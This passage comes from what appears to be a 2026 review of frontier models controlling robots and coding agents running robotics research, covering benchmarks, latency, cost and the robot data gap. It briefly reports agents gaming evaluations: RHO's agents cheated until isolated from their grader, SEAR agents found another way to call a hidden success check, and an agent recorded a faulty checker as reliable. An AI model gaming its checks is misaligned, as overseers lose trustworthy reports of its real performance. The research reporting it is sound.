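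The comparison was slightly unfair to the specialized policies, because Astra also received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it. But the extra text and the supporting software can't explain most of Astra's success, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash had both and succeeded in only 0.9% and 1.9% of trials.

Real arms show the same pattern. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a test in which RoboCurve connected Astra to two arms. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It could find the piece, grip its knob and carry it to the slot, but often failed in the last few millimeters. A report led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, found near-perfect scores in simulation but no success in 11 attempts to insert a plug.

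Zhang and colleagues had also planned a full series of trials on real robots. They stopped after Astra repeatedly chose unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

It isn't clear why Astra struggles with precision. It may not know how objects behave when they touch, it may misjudge positions in the images, or the interface may give it too little information. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but one of their experiments suggests that understanding the task is usually not the problem. In 340 trials that they could match with earlier ones, they gave Astra a worked example of the task from a different scene. Its success rate fell from 22.9% without an example to 17.9% when the example included images, and to 12.9% when it was only text. Perhaps Astra already knew what to do but couldn't do it accurately enough. It may also have copied positions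 from the example that were wrong for the new scene.

Specialized models have trouble with precision too. DM0.5 failed five out of six precision trials, and Physical Intelligence found that its general robot model could easily pick up a screwdriver but needed further reinforcement learning to line it up quickly with a tiny screw. Precision is therefore unsolved across robotics, though Astra is further behind.

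### How much depends on the setup

Astra looked much more precise in other tests. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, it watched a video of a person fitting eight parts together into four pairs, then did the same with a real arm in eight of ten trials. It turned six dice to show a requested number in all ten trials, and hit a target with a thrown object in nine of ten. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups. In the other, folding a towel with both arms moving at once, it succeeded in three of five trials.

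These parts may have been easier to fit than a puzzle piece. Astra also had depth measurements, could write its own programs, and had up to two hours per trial, and these advantages may account for much of the difference.

Being able to write code seems to help in simulation as well. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports a success rate of 66.3% when Astra controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it had the coding tool Codex. These figures probably come from the Nvidia study in which the best specialized model reached 51%. If so, Astra beat that model by about 15 percentage points without Codex and 24 with it.

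Results also depend on the benchmark. On RoboDojo, Astra failed every trial that involved inserting tubes into a rack. But *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it succeeded 92% of the time on a RoboMME task that involved inserting a peg, while the best specialized entry on the leaderboard succeeded at most 35% of the time. RoboMME tests whether a robot can remember what it has seen, such as how many times something happened or where an object went. Overall, Astra completed 737 of 800 trials, or 92.1%, compared with 60.8% for the best specialized entry. People scored 90.5%, but with a different interface.

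Writing code helps less if the model has to write it all in advance. Toropov first had Astra write a complete classical control program for a real two-armed robot, which had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. The program succeeded in 30% of the scenes and almost always failed on unusual shapes such as clamps, because a programmer has to anticipate every case. When Astra watched the scene and chose the movements itself, it succeeded in 90%. Toropov also had it choose predefined movements from text descriptions, which succeeded only 25% of the time, even on an easier test.

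A success rate therefore measures a model together with its cameras, tools and time limit. This mildly supports the cognition-first view, since researchers can improve tools and interfaces much faster than they can build better robot hands, and AI could do much of the programming.

### Improvement in two months

The clearest evidence of progress comes from Ember-0, a benchmark run by XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company. It has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. According to iFeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), XDOF can finish all 480 trials in a day by running six workstations in parallel, and people label the failed grasps and collisions.

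GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2%, a gain too large to be due to chance. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 valid attempts. Cloth and rope are hard to handle because they change shape whenever the robot touches them, so the model has to keep locating the corners and folds.

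XDOF's robots had no sense of touch. The new results show that a better model can do more with cameras and ordinary grippers than the previous model did, so the robot's body was not what limited it on some of these tasks. The results don't refute Brooks's argument that dexterity requires touch, because many skilled tasks depend on touch more than spreading out a T-shirt does.

XDOF expects models to reach the top of its benchmark before long, but plenty of household work would still remain. In November, a month after previewing a similar test with physical arms, Artificial Analysis published results for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

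GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 trials, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. It also always walked to its goal, as did every other model. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and they did almost as badly with the dishwasher.

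The conveyor result is interesting because fitting a part requires some precision. However, a simulated part behaves more consistently than a real one, so code from the practice attempts may work well in later trials.

### Seconds and dollars

Astra is too slow for many tasks it could otherwise do. On Ember-0, the average wait for a decision fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. Huxiu reports a wait of 18.56 seconds in another test and compares it with a BMW production line, where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, so two decisions would leave no time to move the arm.

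Walking is even more demanding. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra controlled a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulation was paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over while waiting. To keep up, Astra would have had to answer each call in 0.12 seconds, more than 300 times faster than it did.

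Anthropic also pauses its simulator between calls. It expects models to keep getting faster, so it wants to estimate how well they could control robots if they were fast enough. This is reasonable as long as readers treat the scores as upper bounds. If Astra's delay kept falling by a third every two months, as it did on Ember-0, it would take about two years to reach a tenth of a second. That estimate relies on only two measurements, though, and OpenAI could reduce the delay sooner by offering a smaller model.

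Frequent calls also cost money. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists standard prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. Each call resends much of the earlier conversation, so a part-assembly trial used 13 million tokens on average, although OpenAI charges less for repeated input. Toropov's much simpler trials cost about $5 each. Huxiu reports an extreme case in which putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55.

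Better software around the same model can reduce these costs considerably. Jia and colleagues built a second version of their system in which Astra submits a short sequence of measurements, arm movements and gripper commands instead of a single step. The software runs the sequence and returns control to Astra early only if something unexpected happens, such as a missing depth measurement or an arm that misses its target. The table shows the average time and cost of successful trials.

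| Task | Original: success, time, cost | With sequences: success, time, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling four pairs of parts | 8/10, 37.2 min, $16.62 | 5/5, 7.6 min, $3.82 |
| Building a block pyramid | 10/10, 21.6 min, $11.69 | 5/5, 10.0 min, $4.19 |
| Building two towers | 10/10, 20.6 min, $9.92 | 5/5, 6.6 min, $2.82 |
| Turning six dice | 10/10, 37.9 min, $21.07 | 5/5, 17.1 min, $7.52 |
| Throwing at a target | 9/10, 11.1 min, $8.24 | 4/5, 3.6 min, $1.69 |

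The time fell by more than half on every task and the cost by more than 60%. The robot showed no sign of becoming less reliable, although five trials per task could easily be too few to reveal a small decline. It is still slower than a person, who could turn over six dice in a few seconds. The method helps only when the scene stays still, because Astra can't plan a sequence for an object that someone is about to move.

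### A slow model above a fast one

Many roboticists therefore want to divide the work. A large general model would interpret the scene and decide what to do every few seconds, while a small model on the robot would handle contact, balance and sudden changes. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't take over everything in robotics, because it reacts too slowly to changes around it.

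*VICTR* (2026), which presents a specialized robot model, includes a pilot study that supports this division. Astra controlled the arms in bursts of one to three seconds. It planned well, but the specialized policies carried out the movements better.

Combining general models with VLAs has given mixed results. Huxiu reports that a VLA's success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% when Astra reviewed its proposed actions, with no new robot data or training. In Anthropic's earlier test, general models mostly made a VLA worse. The results may differ because Astra is a better supervisor, or because a VLA that succeeds less than 6% of the time has a lot of room to improve.

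The Galbot Team had Astra share control with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and together they completed 48% of selected RoboDojo tasks. Sharing control used 45% fewer tokens than having Astra do everything. With a multi-fingered hand, shared control succeeded in five of ten trials. When Astra controlled the fingers directly, it struggled to coordinate their contacts with the object.

If the fast model has to learn from human demonstrations, the separate-bottleneck view is still right about the part of the job that needs quick reactions. *VICTR* suggests an alternative, distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Jia and colleagues found that experience Astra had saved from earlier trials made a weaker model faster and more successful, so some of Astra's skill transfers. But distillation works best for skills the large model already has, and Astra succeeded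 in only 4% of RoboDojo's precision trials, which leaves few good examples to copy.

Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, doubts the division will last. He told Williams that one large model could eventually be good at both reasoning and movement. The model would have to be much faster, or the robot would need chips powerful enough to run it onboard.

### What OpenAI trained Astra on

People disagree about whether Astra learned to control robots from robot data. Huxiu describes it as a general model that OpenAI had not trained specially for robots. But Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes it as the first publicly released model of its kind pretrained on both first-person video of people and teleoperation data, and credits this training for its ability to control robots. Vedder gives no source for the claim.

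The phrase "without robot training" causes part of the confusion. Jia and colleagues used Astra without any training for their tasks or surroundings, and Zhang and colleagues did no fine-tuning for theirs. Both descriptions cover only what the testers did, so OpenAI could have already trained the model on thousands of hours of robot recordings.

OpenAI's public statements don't establish where Astra's ability came from. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't mention robots. That omission is weak evidence, since companies rarely list their training data in a launch announcement. The spokesperson who told Shao about the robotics reorganization didn't explain the source of the ability either.

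Some circumstantial evidence supports Vedder's account. OpenAI had about 100 people recording teleoperation data in a laboratory, although press reports on it, such as GizChina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret*, don't link it to Astra. Astra's improvement was also oddly specific to robot control. It scored 61.2 on a broad index of model intelligence that OpenAI cites, barely above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9), and below Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7). Yet in RoboCurve's test, Astra put the block in the bowl 19 times out of 20, while Fable 5.1 did so only eight times out of 20. Something other than general intelligence, at least as that index measures it, made Astra better at controlling an arm.

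Robot data could explain the improvement, but so could better vision and spatial reasoning. Astra also improved on tasks that involve no robots. It scored 92.7% on a test of finding the right spot on a computer screen, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.9%, and 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, up from 83.3%. Judging exactly where to click and how the parts of a machine fit together takes some of the same skills as positioning a gripper.

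Huxiu reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, said his team switched its control framework to Astra on the day of its release and raised its scores on every benchmark to about 99% overnight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 now does slightly better. If Anthropic has no robot recordings of its own, this would suggest that a model can learn to control robots without them. But Anthropic may also have trained on robot data, and both companies' models were probably trained on public robotics videos and code.

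Suppose first that Astra had no special robot data. That would be good evidence for the cognition-first view, because a company would have produced a leading robot controller while working on other things. It would also weaken the claim that robots need huge collections of demonstrations, at least for slow tasks that need little precision. But the comparison with Fable 5.1 would still suggest that robots might gain little if automated researchers mainly improved mathematics and coding. The researchers would also have to improve vision and spatial reasoning.

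If Vedder is right, Astra's success supports the separate-bottleneck view's claim about data, and each new physical skill might depend on someone recording it. But the amount of data might be manageable. A hundred people working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, from February 2025 until Astra's release could have recorded at most about 300,000 hours. That is 3% of the 10 million hours that, by some estimates, a general robot model needs, though first-person video could have added much more.

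Both explanations could be partly true. General training may have taught Astra to understand scenes and plan actions, while a modest amount of robot data taught it to turn those plans into gripper positions. In that case, general progress would reduce the need for robot data but not remove it, and the main question would be how much data each new skill requires. OpenAI could measure the effect of robot data by training two smaller models that differ only in whether their training includes it, then comparing how well each controls an arm.

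## Whether AI agents can do robotics research on their own

The weakest premise of the cognition-first view is that automated researchers will solve the remaining problems in robotics. The most direct test is to give AI agents robots and see how much progress they make without help, which several groups did in 2026.

They used coding agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. To improve a robot's policy, an agent repeats four steps:

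1. Reset the scene, for example by pulling a pin back out of its hole.
2. Run the current policy.
3. Check whether it succeeded.
4. Study the recordings, decide what went wrong, and revise the policy's code or its training.

Coding agents already work this way on ordinary software. But software usually comes with tests that an agent can easily run after every change, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. For a robot, somebody has to build the check, and the check can be wrong. In one comparison the paper cites, the best of thirteen AI systems for judging whether a robot had succeeded had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

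Testing ideas can also take far more resources than generating them. Li and colleagues describe a system in which a language model writes practice environments for robots. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees but takes about a day on eight graphics processors, because the system has to test the environments by training policies in them. They conclude that trustworthy evidence about what a program does is increasingly scarcer than the program itself.

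### ENPIRE's robot laboratory

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., June 2026), researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley reported running the whole loop on real robots. They built eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent.

People guided the setup stage. For each task, an agent wrote a reset procedure, wrote a program to check for success, and set limits on where the arms could move. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, specified how accurate and fast the check had to be, and commented on the results. For inserting pins, the agent's check combined the camera image with the gripper's height and an estimate of the contact force. For threading a zip tie, it used two cameras, because a miss can look like a success from one side. After setup, the agents could use these programs but not change them, so they couldn't raise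 their scores by making a check more lenient.

In the pin task, the reset procedure also picked up the pin and held it over the hole, so the agents' experiments concentrated on the insertion. This saves a lot of robot time, but the resulting policy covers only the insertion, which is the hardest part of the job.

In the autonomous stage, the agents tried to raise the success rate without human help. They could search the internet, read papers, write control programs, or train neural networks by imitation or reinforcement learning. Each agent tested its ideas on its own robot. The agents shared their code and copied whatever had worked at other stations.

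Xiao and colleagues concentrated on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T), putting pins into 4-millimeter holes, seating a graphics processor in its socket, and cutting a zip tie. They report a 99% success rate on tasks including Push-T, the pins and the zip tie, but they count a trial as successful if the robot finishes within eight retries. With eight independent tries, a robot would need only a 44% chance of success on each to reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. The real tries were not independent, because the robot could react to its last mistake, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of dexterity. Allowing retries is reasonable for a task like placing pins, but not for a job in which the first mistake breaks something.

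The comparison between simulation and reality is more informative than the 99%. Xiao and colleagues gave Push-T to three agents, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. All three solved it in simulation, where the first two reached 95% in about two hours and Kimi took about twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed.

The agents and the task were the same, so the difference must come from the physical world. Friction and the robot's own movements vary from one real trial to the next, so an agent can mistake a lucky trial for a better policy. This is good evidence for the separate-bottleneck view, though several stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

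### Eight robots for a 2.5-fold gain

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much adding robots helped. Reaching the top score on Push-T took about five hours with one robot and one agent, and about two hours with eight of each. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

Eight times the equipment therefore made the work on Push-T only 2.5 times faster, and total robot time rose from 5 hours to 16. By Amdahl's law, this is the expected speedup if about 31% of the work can't be divided among robots. In that case, even an unlimited number of robots would make the work only about 3.2 times faster. Each robot also spent a smaller share of the time running experiments, because the agents spent more of their time reading about each other's work. Token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight.

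However, the robots' idle time is partly evidence against the separate-bottleneck view. The robots stood still while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to answer. During those periods, thinking was the slow part of the research, so a faster model would have saved time without new hardware.

### Separating learning from luck

An agent's success rate can rise even if it isn't learning, because more attempts give it more chances to succeed by luck. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the AI company Luma AI, tried to separate learning from luck. It tested seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, using more than four years of agent running time in total.

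A SEAR agent can keep a library of programs and notes between tasks. The study compared agents that had a library with agents that started every task without one. It also compared one long session with the best of three short sessions that took the same total time. A separate judge tested each final program on starting positions the agent had never seen. Most simulated experiments ran three times to show how much the results varied.

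The value of a long session depended on how quickly a model had its first success. On RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically first succeeded after 21 minutes. It scored 46.9% in one two-hour session and 48.5% with the best of three 40-minute sessions, so the longer session didn't help. Kimi K3 typically needed 88 minutes. It scored 30.1% in the long session but only 6.4% with the best of three short ones, which usually ended before it had submitted a program.

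Libraries helped most when a model succeeded sometimes but not reliably. When a model's success rate without a library was between 30% and 80%, adding one raised it by 12 percentage points on average. Above 80%, the gain was less than one point. Below 30%, it was three points, because weak models saved little worth reusing.

The library's contents also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol's RoboLab score fell from 46.9% to 42.4% when it used its own library, but rose to 60.6% when it used one written by Claude Opus 5. One agent can therefore build on another's work without any change to its underlying model, as the cognition-first view requires.

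Agents can also inherit mistakes from earlier sessions. In one run, an Opus agent wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly, but calibrated it on only 16 attempts. The program later labeled 699 attempts successful, and about 91% of those labels were wrong. The agent had recorded as fact that the program was reliable, so every later session stopped trying too soon. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

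### Practice and testing on real robots

SEAR's physical tasks were to put a banana in a bowl, do Push-T, stand a cup upright, stack blocks, and spell "SEAR" with letters. Each agent started with an empty library and could practice each task for up to 12 hours, resetting the scene itself. An operator then arranged ten new scenes per task, and the robot attempted each one once.

The agents had to write a program that could run without them. Wang and colleagues also tested two of the agents live, with the model choosing commands as it observed the scene. These live tests used only five scenes per task, and partial success earned half a point on most tasks.

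| Model | Program written in advance | Acting live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.6% | not tested |

Astra did much better when it controlled the robot live than when it wrote a program to do so. When acting live, it often noticed from a new image that something had gone wrong and corrected it. But a live trial took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a program. Fable scripted nearly everything even when acting live, so its two scores were similar. A model's skill at controlling a robot is therefore a poor guide to its skill at research, which should produce something that works without the researcher.

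The programs also did worse on new scenes than in practice. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded on all ten of the operator's scenes, and two succeeded on just four. The agents' own resets had rarely produced difficult starting positions. In Push-T, only 10 of Opus's 64 practice attempts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, while 6 of the operator's 10 scenes did.

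Wang and colleagues examined all 116 trials that failed or only partly succeeded. The task was physically possible in every scene. In 87 of the trials, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after one bad result during practice. Fable, for example, decided that the arm could reach no farther than 0.49 meters, but the arm could have reached 0.56 meters with the gripper tilted 15 degrees.

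This gives some support to the cognition-first view. The robots were capable of doing better, but the agents fell short because they drew broad conclusions from single incidents without retesting those conclusions. Future models may well be careful enough to avoid this. But each physical score comes from a single practice run, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

The same system also worked on a robot hand with 22 joints. Within two and a half hours, Fable 5.1 had taught it to type on a number pad at more than five keys a second. The hand then typed the first 100 digits of pi three times, with one wrong digit in total. The dexterity is impressive, but typing is an almost ideal research problem because the keys stay where they are and a computer can check every keystroke.

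### Three variants

In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon and two universities, an agent does most of its research in simulation. The agent first built a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph and a description of the objects. It then invented tasks that exposed weaknesses in its control software and fixed those weaknesses. After that, it worked on the real robot for about ten minutes per task. After each physical attempt, it corrected the simulator and used it to compare several possible repairs before trying again.

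SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 physical trials at folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, while the best alternative succeeded in 3. Supporters of the cognition-first view would expect good experimental design to replace hours of robot time in this way. A person still had to prepare and watch the robot, but could do so in one sitting.

In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rewrite all of a robot's control software at once. The main experiments ran entirely in simulation. The system, from Berkeley and the chip company AMD, kept any version that was the best so far on some tasks, even if it was worse on others, because a promising approach can perform poorly at first. The final version succeeded in 45.0% of trials on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the layout and instructions of familiar household tasks. The best earlier system that wrote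 programs succeeded in 18.2%, and the VLA π0.5 in 12.8%.

RHO's agents cheated in early experiments, so Elmaaroufi and colleagues had to isolate them from the software that graded them. SEAR's agents also found shortcuts. When the researchers tried to hide the simulator's success check in a pilot experiment, two models found another way to call it within a single session. A coding agent that is good at finding bugs will also find bugs in the test, so researchers have to make the test more secure.

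*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the robot company EngineAI, did its research on real hardware and split the work between two agents. A "researcher" agent chose the approach and decided when to abandon it, while an "engineer" agent wrote the code and ran the trials. The agents had to calibrate the platform themselves. People supplied each task's goal and a list of the objects, positions and variations that the program had to handle.

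PyRUA-REAL succeeded in an average of 91.1% of trials across eight tasks, including playing tic-tac-toe and folding a towel. This figure combines attempts from different stages of development, so it doesn't measure how well the final programs work. Plugging in an Ethernet cable was the hardest task. After ten days, the agents had no program that could do it without an agent's help, although the robot succeeded when an agent helped during the attempt.

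PyRUA-REAL also scored about 84% on simulated RoboDojo tasks, where Astra succeeded in only 22.5% of trials when it controlled the arms directly. PyRUA-REAL had an advantage because it develops a program for each task through repeated trials. Still, the difference suggests that a few rounds of experiment can make up for much of what a general model lacks when it first attempts a task.

### How much AI helps people who are new to robots

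Two experiments by Anthropic give a sense of how quickly AI has become more useful in robotics. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic employees split into two teams, and each team tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team finished seven of eight tasks, while the other finished six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Much of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, for which the internet offered several methods and some wrong advice. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

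None of the participants was an expert in robotics, so the experiment doesn't show how much Claude would help a roboticist. It also involved only two small teams and lasted one day, and the people without Claude were used to working with it.

In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 did four of the tasks in under 10 minutes. The same four had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without Claude 361 minutes. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 could not even connect to the robot without help.

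But Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock it toward the starting point, but it couldn't control where the ball went. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. The model was far faster than the volunteers at the parts that resemble ordinary programming, but no more successful at controlling the ball. Ilie and colleagues add that none of the tasks required developing a low-level control policy, since the dog came with software for walking.

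### The work that people still do

In all of these projects, people chose the main tasks, built the equipment and decided what would count as success. They also kept the equipment working. Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the ENPIRE robots, and SEAR's agents wore through a set of gripper pads while practicing. *RESET* (2026), whose system practices in simulation, notes that physical research like ENPIRE's puts hours of wear on the robot and requires special reset mechanisms and checks written for each robot.

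Agents are taking over some of the work of resetting and checking experiments. ENPIRE's agents wrote their own resets and checks with human guidance, and SEAR's agents had to learn how to reset each physical task. Making sure that the experiments measure the right thing is harder to hand over.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which coding agents worked to improve a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. People could repair the testing system but not write any of the robot's code.

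The agents did some good research. In one task, the condiments started out of view, and the testing system at first misreported the problem, so the agent kept trying to fix the wrong thing. After a person corrected the report, the agent asked for a model that could choose where to look, found a bug in the software it received, and built a working search skill.

Yet the robot never completed the fridge task. In each of the last twenty rounds, it failed to identify the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes. Its vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. The agent responded by writing geometric rules until that one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about three thousand lines of code. Other agents eventually installed better-suited models, but the robot's programs never used them.

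People had to repair the testing system about twice for every improvement it accepted. Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck. An improvement can help only if the system describes the failure correctly, the agent can change whatever caused it, and the test can detect the difference. These conditions usually take little effort to meet in software development, but in robotics somebody has to engineer each one.

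The experiment ran in simulation, so fragile hardware and a shortage of robots can't explain the result. A better agent might have repaired the testing system, but it would then have been changing the tests that judged its own work. The false successes in SEAR and the cheating in RHO are good reasons to require an independent check of such changes. This was also one experiment with one design, and a better testing system might have needed far fewer repairs.

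People may also have to teach agents the basics before the agents can improve on their own. *RACaP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that writes robot software. In preliminary experiments, most attempts failed in ways that gave the agent little idea what to fix. The researchers therefore gave it a fixed curriculum first, after which it could do 48 of 90 household tasks. When they let it choose what to improve, it gained only one more of those tasks, but its success rate on altered versions of such tasks, which it had not practiced, rose from 32.8% to 45.0%.

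### Whether agents have advanced robot learning in general

Almost all of these results are better policies for particular tasks. Robotics research also includes inventing methods that other people can use on other robots. AI agents will probably also need to invent such methods to make robotics tractable, because there are far too many physical tasks to spend hours of robot time on each.

Some evidence suggests that the agents' work can carry over to new tasks and settings. ENPIRE's agents did well at inserting graphics processors after reading a summary of what other agents had learned from inserting pins. SEAR's agents reused grasping and control programs in a different simulator, though solutions to specific tasks did not transfer. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a coding agent explore for longer produced better results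 on unseen scenes than any previous method, on several kinds of robot and without demonstrations. The agent acquired broad skills, but people had devised the exploration method.

The agents have been less inventive when working on learning methods. In ENPIRE's pin task, they tried dozens of ideas. The most valuable was to keep the policy close to the demonstrated actions during reinforcement learning, an established technique that raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Choosing the right known technique is a large part of a research engineer's job, but it doesn't give other laboratories anything new.

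SEAR tested this more directly by having Opus train π0.5 on data from the programs that agents had written. The trained model did better than the program it learned from on only 15 of 305 tasks, and worse on 126. But when the testers moved the camera, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, while the trained model kept 69%. The trained model scored 20.8% on RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% on those with at least 300. The agent automated the usual way of training a robot but did not reduce the amount of data it needs.

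Some researchers hope for recursive self-improvement, in which an agent also gets better at improving itself. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) looked for this in a simulated robot agent that could rewrite only the text its language model reads. The agent carried improvements from one task to another. It also made one promising change to its method of improvement, but repeated runs did not clearly confirm the benefit. In an earlier attempt, it had filled this method, which was meant to be general, with operating instructions for that robot, and only a rule written by people kept the change from counting as a better method. Zhou, Yang and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2026 in *Who Improves the Robot?* and, according to Li and colleagues, argued that no robot project had yet demonstrated independently verified recursive self-improvement.

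The closest thing to a general advance may be a result in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which presents a system for automated research on computers. Without human help, the system developed an evolution strategy, a method that improves a controller by testing many small variations of it. The new method matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, on five of seven simulated control tasks that it had not encountered before. The algorithm can be reused on other tasks, but a modest improvement in simulated control is still far from a learning method as good as a child's, which proponents of the cognition-first view hope for.

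## Whether simulation and video can replace experience on real robots

Robots will need a lot of data until someone finds a learning method as good as a child's. A shortage of data is the most common explanation for why they lag behind other AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* that the founders of Dexory, a warehouse robot maker, consider physical AI "a thousand percent" behind digital AI because it has so little data.

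Language models started with two advantages that robots lacked. People had already written and stored trillions of words that the models could learn from. A computer can also check the results of many tasks the models later practiced, such as programming and proving theorems, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) adds that practice in these fields closely resembles the real work. A program runs by the same rules in training and in use, and mathematicians will probably accept a proof that passes the proof checker Lean. For robots, hardly anyone had stored recordings of arm movements, and no general program can check whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly or tightened a bolt enough.

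### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the robot data shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings, which took a little less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

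*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) notes that the biggest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years.

The collection rate, however, is out of date. Generalist had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of data on handling objects in November 2025, according to the profile *Generalist GEN-0*. By April 2026 it had more than 500,000 hours (57 years), according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻. Much of this data comes from people using handheld grippers, so Goldberg might not count it as robot data.

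At that pace, one company would need about 1,600 years to match the vision-language models. If its dataset doubled every six months instead, it would need five or six years. But people would still have to do the recording, and a hundred thousand years of recording is 877 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 440,000 people.

Goldberg's comparison also assumes that robots need as much data as language models, but they may need far less. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, to read. That is not far from the 10 million hours that a general robot model needs by some estimates. A robot model can also start from a model that can already recognize cups and follow instructions, and it doesn't need some of what language models learn, such as tax law. A five-year-old has been awake for less than 30,000 hours, yet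 handles most objects better than any robot.

A better learning method might therefore need less data, but today's methods could need more than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests. Vedder points out that almost every new web page gave language models something new to learn, while the hundredth recording of someone folding the same towel adds very little. GPT-3 also made many mistakes, and mistakes matter more when a robot is carrying hot soup.

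### What recordings of people leave out

In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg explains that the data shortage is worst for manipulation and dexterity because physical work depends on messy details such as friction.

Suppose a gripper with two fingers lifts a glass of weight *W*. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

*N* = *W*/(2μ),

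where μ is the coefficient of friction between the finger and the glass. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If the glass is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger must press with about 3 newtons. If it is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each must press with about 7.5. The two grips look almost identical on camera.

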